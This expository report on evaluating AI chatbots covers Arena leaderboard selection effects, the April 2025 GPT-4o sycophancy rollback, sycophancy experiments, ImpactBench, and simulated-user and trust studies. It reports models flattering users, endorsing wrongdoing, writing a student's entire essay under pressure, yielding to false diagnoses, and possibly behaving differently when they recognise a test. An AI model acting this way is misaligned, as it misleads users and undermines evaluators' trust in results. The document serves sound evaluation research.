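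Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some random error. If a company tests 27 identical copies and each score has a typical error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value on average.

To demonstrate the effect, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

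Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. They asked the organisers to publish every score, limit private testing, show models to voters more evenly, retire models by the same rules for all companies, and announce each removal.

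Arena disputes much of this. It says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It pointed out that the much larger gains Singh and colleagues had simulated depended on how much variation the simulation assumed. It also noted that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, not human votes. But it promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

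Arena is right that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because selecting the highest score takes advantage of that error. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response, on social media, ignored the point about selective publication. New votes remove the random part of the advantage, but the company still benefits from having found, among 27 versions, the one whose style voters like best. Arena considers this a good thing because it helps companies identify their best models. That assumes voters choose the models that serve them best.

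### Whose preferences?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose to be there, so their votes may not represent the public. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study that tried to correct this. The researchers work at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. They paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models, recruited them by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census data.

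Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each of which went to both models at once. They then picked a winner or declared a tie overall and on four qualities: performance on the task; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; and trust, ethics and safety. This produced 119,890 judgements.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Below the top few, the models' scores were often too close to separate. Preferences differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth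 in Britain.

Rankings also depended on the quality being rated. xAI's Grok 3 came second on task performance and eighth on communication style. A company choosing a model for pensioners, or for a task where style matters little, could therefore choose the wrong one by following the overall ranking. The shifts in rank overstate some of these differences, though, because a tiny change in score can move a model several places when scores are close.

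Participants' ratings distinguished the models least on trust, ethics and safety, where they declared a tie in 65% of comparisons, compared with only 10% for the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that either the models were similarly safe or ordinary conversations about subjects such as sport and cooking rarely reveal the differences. Such ratings are also self-reports, which can differ from how much people actually rely on a system.

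Sending every message to both models makes the comparison fairer but the conversation less natural. If only one model asks a useful question, the user still has to write a single reply to both. The method may therefore undervalue models that are good at drawing out missing information. Difficulty doing this was one of the main weaknesses of the chatbots in the Oxford medical study.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

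In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users had liked the update in tests, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Among other changes, the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

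Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and their usage with those of other users. These results were also positive. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease and released the update.

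The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April OpenAI had seen that the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let personality and behaviour problems block a launch even when user data looks good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

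OpenAI gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. But its account shows a weakness in the procedure, which used these ratings to train the model and then as one of the measures in the A/B test. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their approval makes a model more flattering, and a test of approval counts this as an improvement.

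### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people approve of advice that makes them behave worse. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions far more often than people answering the same requests did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong every time, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

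The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model that either affirmed the user's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, or disapproved of those actions.

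In the live conversations, the affirming model made people about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where willingness to repair was 21% and 28% lower. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those given affirming advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

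People still rated the affirming responses 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. Wanting to return is different from liking a system, however. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from AI. Participants thought less of the advice when they believed it came from AI, but it influenced them just as much.

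The researchers tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as support, so the study has no neutral comparison. The experiments show a difference between affirmation and disapproval, but they can't show whether people would have been better off with no advice. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because people on the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

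### Do people want even more agreement?

Later experiments suggest that people dislike a model that agrees less than usual, but don't necessarily prefer one that agrees more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. They first tested the versions without people. One test measured how often the model agreed with a user's stated view. In another, they asked factual questions and then repeatedly challenged the model's answers.

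| Version | Agreed with the user's view | Accuracy when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Two hundred people then discussed political topics with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one.

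Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so modest effects could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the version that best kept to correct answers got the worst ratings, which is a problem for anyone who uses ratings to choose a model.

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with results more favourable to users' judgement. Its 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments, charitable giving and public policy. Each person said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary model, talked to a more sycophantic one or had no conversation. Even the ordinary model was sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's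 leaning. Yet people who talked to it ended up further from their initial leanings than people who had no conversation. Talking to it also made their answers slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

The more sycophantic model weakened this effect, and people noticed that it helped less, rating it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter users about as much as users like. They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. The ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

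These findings are consistent if users' approval rises as a model agrees with them more, up to roughly the level of today's models, and then levels off or falls. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the affirming model agreed with people about as much as today's models do and the alternative agreed less, so people preferred the affirming one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary model with one that agreed more, and people preferred the ordinary one. If this is right, a developer will lose approval by making models more candid than they are now, but following ratings won't necessarily lead to ever more flattering models.

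Users gave all these ratings soon after the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and most of them discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. People generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale for those with the sycophantic AI than for those with the neutral one. Feeling understood by the AI accounted for more than half the difference.

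### The case for trusting users

Despite these problems, evaluators have good reasons to ask users what they prefer. Users are often the only ones who know what they are trying to do. Two people may want the same fact in a sentence or in a page, and no answer key can determine which is right. An evaluator who overrules users' choices is replacing their idea of what is good for them with a different one, and needs to justify doing so.

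Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all with technical backgrounds, about how they choose models. Most (82%) tested models informally on their own tasks, and 86% had found that a model felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers then rewrote programming problems to suit particular kinds of user and had AI judges compare the answers from each user's point of view. Tailoring the problems to a beginner raised one model's share of wins against another from 3% to 77%, but rewording them without tailoring changed little. No real beginners took part, so the experiment shows only that the best model can depend on the user's aims. An evaluator would have to learn those aims from users.

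One good reason to overrule a rating is that the user lacked information they would have wanted. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a false medical claim presumably wanted a true one. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. An evaluator who marks down a pleasing falsehood therefore applies a standard that most users share.

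Users' ratings can also miss harm to other people. In the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, the advice affected a friend, partner or colleague who did not rate it. Even a user who understood the situation perfectly might prefer advice that was unfair to that person.

Neither problem arises when a user prefers a warmer tone or a shorter answer. The evaluator may find the tone irritating, but has no good reason to overrule the user.

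### Questions that ratings can answer

Paired votes are good evidence of which of two answers people prefer when they read them and, if the sample is broad enough, of how preferences differ between groups. They suit questions about tone, length, layout and ease of use, where the user's opinion is most of what matters.

Ratings can also show which system is more useful if people can check the result, as a programmer can by running the code. Someone who asks whether a headache is dangerous usually can't check the answer, so their rating depends more on how clear, confident and kind it sounds.

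When the result of a system's help isn't clear right away, evaluators can wait to ask for a rating. For example, a job applicant can better judge feedback on a cover letter after hearing from the employer. Delayed ratings don't help with effects that users never notice, such as a gradual change in their beliefs, or with harm to other people. Evaluators have to measure those effects directly.

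## Can simulated users stand in for people?

Some researchers replace the people in a study with simulated users, which are large language models (LLMs) instructed to play the person in a conversation with the model under test. Another LLM, called the LLM judge, scores the transcript. Unlike an exam, such a test makes the model deal with someone who reveals facts gradually, objects to answers and asks again. Researchers can also rerun it cheaply whenever a new model appears. But it can replace a study with people only if the simulated users behave like real ones and the judge scores what matters to real users.

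### ImpactBench, step by step

ImpactBench, which the MIT Media Lab and several partners released in October 2026, shows how the method works. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compiled 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, some already in use and others submitted by experts. Each metric describes a behaviour that a reader could recognise in a transcript. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe undesirable behaviour, such as encouraging a teenager to keep secrets from parents.

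For a metric about letting users make their own decisions, a test might run as follows:

1. A language model writes a persona and a goal. The user is a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course and wants the model to choose.
2. The same language model plans a few moves for particular turns. In the third turn, for instance, the learner mentions that the enrolment deadline is close.
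3. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the learner in a conversation of up to six turns. It words its messages to fit the replies, but makes the planned moves when they are due.
4. GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge, looks for an invitation to the learner to weigh up the two courses. A comparison that the model writes on its own does not count.
5. The model passes if the judge finds the desirable behaviour. On a metric for undesirable behaviour, it passes if the judge finds none.

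Each metric has three scenarios, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version. That makes 4,854 conversations per model and 48,540 for all ten models.

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They differed much more on the second measure, where scores ranged from 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. They did worst on learning, avoiding undesirable behaviour in only 16.3% of evaluations. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 first asked a student for ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay and introduced the draft as "ready to paste in".

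The simulated user is told to make the model fail and to change tactics if it resists, so the 53.1% does not mean that ordinary users meet undesirable behaviour in almost half of their conversations. Reviewers judged that 71% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Some metrics may also be faulty. All ten models failed every time on the metrics for intruding on a user's planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the scoring before they blame the models.

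ImpactBench scores what models do, not what happens to people. A model can pass a metric for supporting independence without making anyone more independent. The project's website gives each model an "AI Nutrition Label" with a grade for "Overall Impact", B− for GPT-5.6 Luna and C+ for Claude Sonnet 5, but the researchers did not measure anyone's health, learning or relationships. They acknowledge this in their paper and call the metrics proxies. They also tested the models without the memory, safeguards and standing instructions that a finished product may add.

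### Checking the judge

To find out whether the judge's verdicts were right, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked 19 outside experts to assess a sample of conversations. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, since two people who decide by tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, written *κ*, corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

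ImpactBench reports a kappa of 0.667. With an observed agreement of 0.833, this implies a chance agreement of about 0.5:

(0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667

If the judge and the experts each pass half of the conversations, chance agreement is 50%, because they would both pass 25% and both fail another 25% by chance. The judge therefore achieved two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. If both sides had passed 90% of conversations, chance agreement would have been 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, and the same 83.3% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.07.

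A kappa of 0.667 is respectable, but there is little evidence for it. A majority verdict requires several reviewers, and only 36 conversations had more than one. Those conversations covered four metrics from a single benchmark and came from an earlier set of models. If the kappa was calculated from them, it corresponds to 30 agreements out of 36, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 92%.

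The experts, who could choose pass, borderline or fail, also disagreed with one another. Pairs of experts agreed only 44% of the time on whether a model had supported a learner's own reasoning, and between 70% and 73% of the time on the other three metrics. Some reviewers objected to the definitions, asking for example whether talking to friends online counts as "real-world" social contact. Where experts interpret a behaviour differently, a more accurate judge won't resolve their disagreement about the score.

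Judges may also be biased towards related models. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, describes a "self-preference" bias, in which an AI judge favours models from its own family even when it shouldn't be able to recognise them. ImpactBench's judge is GPT-5.6 Luna, and the two models with the best overall scores are GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna itself. They may deserve those scores, but results from a second judge made by another company would be more convincing.

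### Simulated patients in the Oxford study

Bean and colleagues also ran the Oxford medical study with simulated users, which allows a direct comparison with real ones. They gave a language model each scenario and the two questions participants had to answer, and told it to consult one of the three chatbots before answering. They ran each of the ten scenarios ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

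| | Models alone | Simulated users | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | below 34.5% |
| Picks the right action | 56.3% | 57.3% | below 44.2% |

Simulated users named a relevant condition less often than the models did alone, but the drop was much smaller than with people. They chose an action as well as the models did alone, so a developer who relied on simulated users would have concluded that conversation does not make that choice worse.

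Simulated users who score too high could still be useful if they struggled with the same scenarios as real users. For choosing an action, simulated users' scores on each scenario were weakly related to real users' scores. Where simulated users of GPT-4o did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only about 3 points better. With Command R+, real users did 2 points better, with a margin of error that included zero. For naming conditions, Bean and colleagues found no relationship with any of the chatbots. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, but they do not support using simulated users to find the topics on which real users will fail.

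The simulated users were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten simulated users chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Repeating a conversation with the same simulator is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. More repetitions make the average look precise without adding the variety found among real patients.

### Simulated customers

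Two studies from 2026 used people instead of simulated users in τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark for customer service. An AI agent works for an airline or an online shop. A customer makes a request, such as a flight change or a refund, and the agent has to follow company policy and make the right changes in a database. A program checks the result.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, an effect Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode", and its success rate reached 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

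The transcripts suggest why the simulated customers were easier to serve. The simulators tended to give their full name, email address and order number in the first message, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. When something went wrong, people sometimes complained that it was ridiculous, but simulators politely tried another approach. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs. GPT-4o also wrote few short messages.

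To put such differences on a common scale, Zhou and colleagues calculate

similarity = 100 × 2 × smaller rate ÷ (human rate + simulator rate)

A behavior scores 100 for similarity when people and simulated users show it at equal rates. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, so their similarity score is 100 × 2 × 1.0 ÷ 30.0, or about 7. An overall index combines many such comparisons with how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it. Zhou and colleagues found an index of 92.7 when they compared groups of people with one another, and 76.0 for the best simulator.

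People in this experiment were acting too, so the gap between simulators and actual customers, who have more at stake, may be wider still.

The study also casts doubt on automatic scoring. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined closely as an evaluator, rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and overestimated customers' willingness to use it again. People also considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the database-checking program marked as failures. The success rates of 63.6% and 77.8% therefore measure how often the agent passed the program's check, which can differ from how often it satisfied customers.

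Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran all the shop tasks with simulated users, then tested 18 of them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the simulated runs with GPT-4o as the agent, changing only the simulated customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Someone comparing two agents tested with different simulators could mistake a difference like that for progress.

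The 18 tasks covered six levels of difficulty equally, from tasks on which simulated customers had failed all five attempts to tasks on which they had succeeded every time. Simulated customers therefore averaged 50% by design, and American participants came close, at 45.2%. But the gaps were much larger at some levels of difficulty. Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers never had, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had succeeded in three of five attempts (60%). Chance explains some of the first gap, because simulated customers can fail a task five times in a row through bad luck.

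Success rates also differed between groups, which the average did not show. White Americans who spoke Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly the simulated rate. Black Americans who spoke African American English succeeded 39.4% of the time, so the simulated rate was about 11 points too high for them. This difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A company that tested its agent only with simulated customers would not have known that the agent served one group worse.

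### Why simulators differ from people

Developers train language models to write clearly, cooperate and follow instructions, so a model playing a customer or patient is clearer and more cooperative than most real ones. A simulated user also has all the details of its case in its instructions, while a real customer may have lost the order number and a real patient may not know which symptoms matter. A model playing that patient has medical knowledge, which may help it mention the right symptoms and recognise a good answer.

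If that explanation is right, a more capable model is not necessarily a better simulator. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's rank on Chatbot Arena and how closely it resembled real users. They also used their findings to write instructions for GPT-5-mini to act more like a person. On 50 tasks, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

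Simulated users can also be too demanding. ImpactBench deliberately makes its users persistent, and few people would press a model so hard for a bad answer. A simulated test can therefore overstate or understate a model's quality, depending partly on the instructions given to the simulated users, so researchers can't correct the result by subtracting a fixed amount. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not determine how much this had affected their results.

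Scripting simulated users more tightly makes results more repeatable. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran the same scenarios several times with and without planned moves, and had a model check which of the intended topics each conversation covered. Results differed between repeated conversations on 6.1% of these checks with the planned moves and 18.9% without them. The moves ensure that every model faces the same challenge, but this repeatability doesn't show that a real user would pose that challenge.

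### Training a simulator on real conversations

Data from real users can improve a simulator. *ChatBench* collected conversations in which people used a chatbot to answer exam questions, trained a simulator on part of them, and used it to predict how accurate people would be on questions left out of the training. Training raised the correlation between the simulator's accuracy and people's accuracy by 0.22 to 0.26.

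That is a large gain, since the chatbot's own score correlated with users' accuracy at only about 0.45. But the new questions came from the same study, with the same kinds of task and participant. A simulator trained on how people ask a chatbot about algebra may be poor at imitating how they describe chest pain.

Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised simulators that had been trained to imitate users or to act in a more human way. On τ-bench, these simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, well below the best general-purpose models. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent instead of playing the user. Training on human conversations seems to help most when those conversations closely match the test, so researchers still have to study people first.

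### Linking a simulated test to people's perceptions

Researchers can also use human data to check whether the behaviour a test counts affects people. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for behaviour that makes a model seem human, such as claiming to have feelings or a body, or building a relationship with the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro played users looking for friendship, life coaching, career advice or help with planning. One simulated user might say it felt burnt out and ask what the model had most enjoyed as a child.

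The researchers ran 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models. They used three judge models from different companies to detect 13 kinds of behaviour, and counted a behaviour if at least two judges detected it. This reduces the risk that one judge's preferences decide the result. They measured a fourteenth behaviour, speaking in the first person, by counting pronouns. For most of the behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a test with a single question would often have missed them.

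Members of the public rated the simulated user's messages 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the models it was talking to. The simulated user was therefore believable, but not necessarily typical. Each of the polite, complete messages in τ-bench could have come from a person, although few people wrote that way.

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,101 people talked to a system that showed either a lot of this behaviour or very little. Their perceptions of how human the system seemed agreed with the automated test's measurements, so the test captures something that users notice. Because the experiment compared two extremes, it can't show whether users would notice the smaller differences between commercial models. Seeing a system as human-like also doesn't necessarily harm anyone. Still, ImpactBench has not yet checked its metrics against even the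 perceptions of real users, and it leaves the link between those metrics and effects on users to future research.

### How do current models handle long conversations?

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Philippe Laban and colleagues, is the best-known multi-turn test without people. It found that models scored 39% lower on average when their instructions came over several turns instead of all at once, so a model that scored 80 would drop to about 49. According to Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, the main cause was that models became less reliable as the conversation went on. They made assumptions early, offered a solution too soon and then stuck to it.

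Later models still have trouble when information arrives gradually. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) converted 1,387 diagnostic cases into structured records. Fifteen models first made diagnoses from the complete records, then played a doctor questioning a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Every model did worse in conversation, by 13 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 67% to 32% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64% to 25%. The best result in conversation was 42%, from Kimi-K2.5.

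The fall combines weak interviewing with weak reasoning over many turns, so its cause is partly different from the one Laban and colleagues found. Their models eventually received all the instructions, while the models in *MedRoundsQA* had to ask for the facts and often didn't. For nearly every model in *MedRoundsQA*, at least 90% of the questions were relevant, but the models collected only 10% to 37% of the information in the record, and most usually made a diagnosis before reaching the limit.

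Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, so it is uncertain how large the fall would be for them. Newer models also struggle to resist a user who keeps pressing a false belief, which is a related problem. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without mentioning any new symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%, compared with an average of 32.1% for all nine models.

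Some patients claimed to have a disease that the researchers had invented. Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, accepted the claim in 50.0% of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. GPT-5.6 Luna still changed its leading diagnosis under pressure in 24.0% of these conversations, usually to a third disease that nobody had suggested.

### When is simulation useful?

The sycophancy experiment would have been hard to run with real patients, who differ in their symptoms and may remember new ones halfway through a conversation. Simulation let Manoranjan and colleagues keep the medical facts the same and change only what the patient believed and how they argued. They could also include a patient who expressed mild doubt without suggesting any diagnosis. This patient changed the models' leading diagnosis more often than most patients with a definite belief did, so the models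 were often reacting to disagreement itself.

Mohamed and colleagues used the same advantage to study fairness. They gave identical cases to simulated patients who differed in education, emotional tone, command of the language and occupation. Accuracy was about 7 to 8 points lower for patients with the least education than for those with the most. The gap may differ in size among real patients, because the simulator could be exaggerating how less educated people speak. But the result is a good reason to look for such a gap in real patients.

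Simulation is also useful for finding responses that would be wrong for any user. If a model tells a simulated teenager to hide something dangerous from their parents, the developer has found a problem, even if the rest of the conversation is unrealistic. Simulation may be the only acceptable way to test how an unproven model responds to users in a suicidal crisis. Finding no faults is weaker evidence about a model than finding one, because real users may say things the simulator would never generate.

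Running ImpactBench's conversations with people would also require more than 24,000 participants if each person took on at most two scenarios, as in the Oxford study, and each additional model would require about 2,400 more. Developers can instead keep the same simulator and judge and look for large changes in the scores, as long as they don't treat those scores as predictions of results with real users.

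Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then asking people to complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases. Researchers would report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same.

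## How can trust in AI be measured?

A study of trust needs people, because a simulated user can accept or reject a model's answer but loses nothing if the answer is wrong. The study also needs to define "trust", which in everyday speech can mean what someone feels about a machine, how good the machine is, or whether the person follows its recommendations. Each has to be measured differently.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

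Research on trust in AI takes many of its terms from studies of autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude. Someone who trusts a person or machine expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trustworthiness is the system's actual capability. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or following a chatbot's advice.

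Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot's trustworthiness depends on how often it answers such questions correctly. The patient's trust is how strongly they expect a correct answer. If they take both medicines because of the reply, they have relied on the chatbot.

Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it isn't worth the effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers, notes that people may also have to rely on a system they don't trust much.

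A benchmark score is evidence of only one part of trustworthiness. Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A shopping assistant might answer every question about washing machines correctly and still steer customers towards the brand that pays its owner most. A test of its knowledge of washing machines would not detect this problem with its purpose, because it would measure only performance.

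### Calibrated trust

More trust helps users only if the system is trustworthy. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Engineers call the first mistake misuse and the second disuse.

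Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, but trust that is calibrated on average can still be wrong for particular tasks. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions about common medicines and 55% of questions about rare ones, and a user asks equally often about both. A user who expects it to be right 75% of the time on every question is correct on average, but will trust its answers about common medicines too little and its answers about rare ones too much. In Lee and See's terms, this user's trust lacks specificity, because it applies to the whole system and not to its separate functions.

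A user who expects 80% accuracy on common medicines and 70% on rare ones does a little better, but has poor resolution, because their trust differs by only 10 points when the chatbot's ability differs by 40.

To measure calibration, researchers need trust and ability on the same scale. A trust rating of five out of seven can't be compared with an accuracy of 75%. Researchers can more usefully ask people how many of the AI's next 20 answers they expect to be right, preferably for each kind of question, and then count how many are.

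### Questionnaires, choices and checks

Questionnaires are the cheapest and most direct way to measure an attitude such as trust. In the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents had at least some trust in language models' answers about elections, public services, climate change, law and health. For personal relationships, the figure was 38%. Regular users trusted the models most, but a survey like this can't show whether using a model creates trust or trust leads people to use it. It also can't show whether 70% is too high, because that depends on how accurate the answers are.

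Researchers usually measure reliance by watching whether people follow advice. In a typical experiment, the participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer and may then change their own. Researchers count how often the final answer matches the AI's and how often the participant changed their answer. Neither number shows whether following the advice was a good idea.

Delegation is a stricter test because the person hands over a decision before seeing the result. Suppose participants earn a dollar for each correct answer and can either answer ten questions themselves or let the AI answer all ten. Someone who expects to get six right should hand over the questions if they expect the AI to get at least seven. The choice shows whether they think the AI would do better than they would, though not by how much.

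Stakes matter in trust experiments because trust, as Lee and See define it, requires vulnerability. A participant with nothing to lose may follow advice out of indifference. Raees and Papangelis contrast judging the mood of a tweet, where a mistake hardly matters, with avoiding an unprofessional email to one's boss. People are less likely to follow bad advice when a correct answer is worth much more to them. Yet 20 of the 22 papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested laypeople or online crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

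Researchers can also record whether people check an answer by opening a source, searching the web or asking a follow-up question. This is easy in a laboratory but harder with records of real conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that such records show what users type next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions. For example, if a user asks about a medicine and then writes "thanks", the record may not show whether they took it or called a pharmacist.

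### Can trust ratings identify the safer system?

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested two shortcuts that researchers often take when they evaluate AI advice. One is to ask people which system they trust. The other is to give people an easier proxy task, predicting what the AI will decide, instead of having them make a decision with its help.

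Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, another 102 people made this judgement themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and both kinds of explanation.

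| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the proxy task (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the real task (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People doing the proxy task trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, while people doing the real task trusted it more when it listed ingredients. A developer who relied on the proxy task would have wrongly predicted which version users would trust more. Trust in the real task was misleading too, because people were worse at catching the AI's mistakes when they used the version they trusted more.

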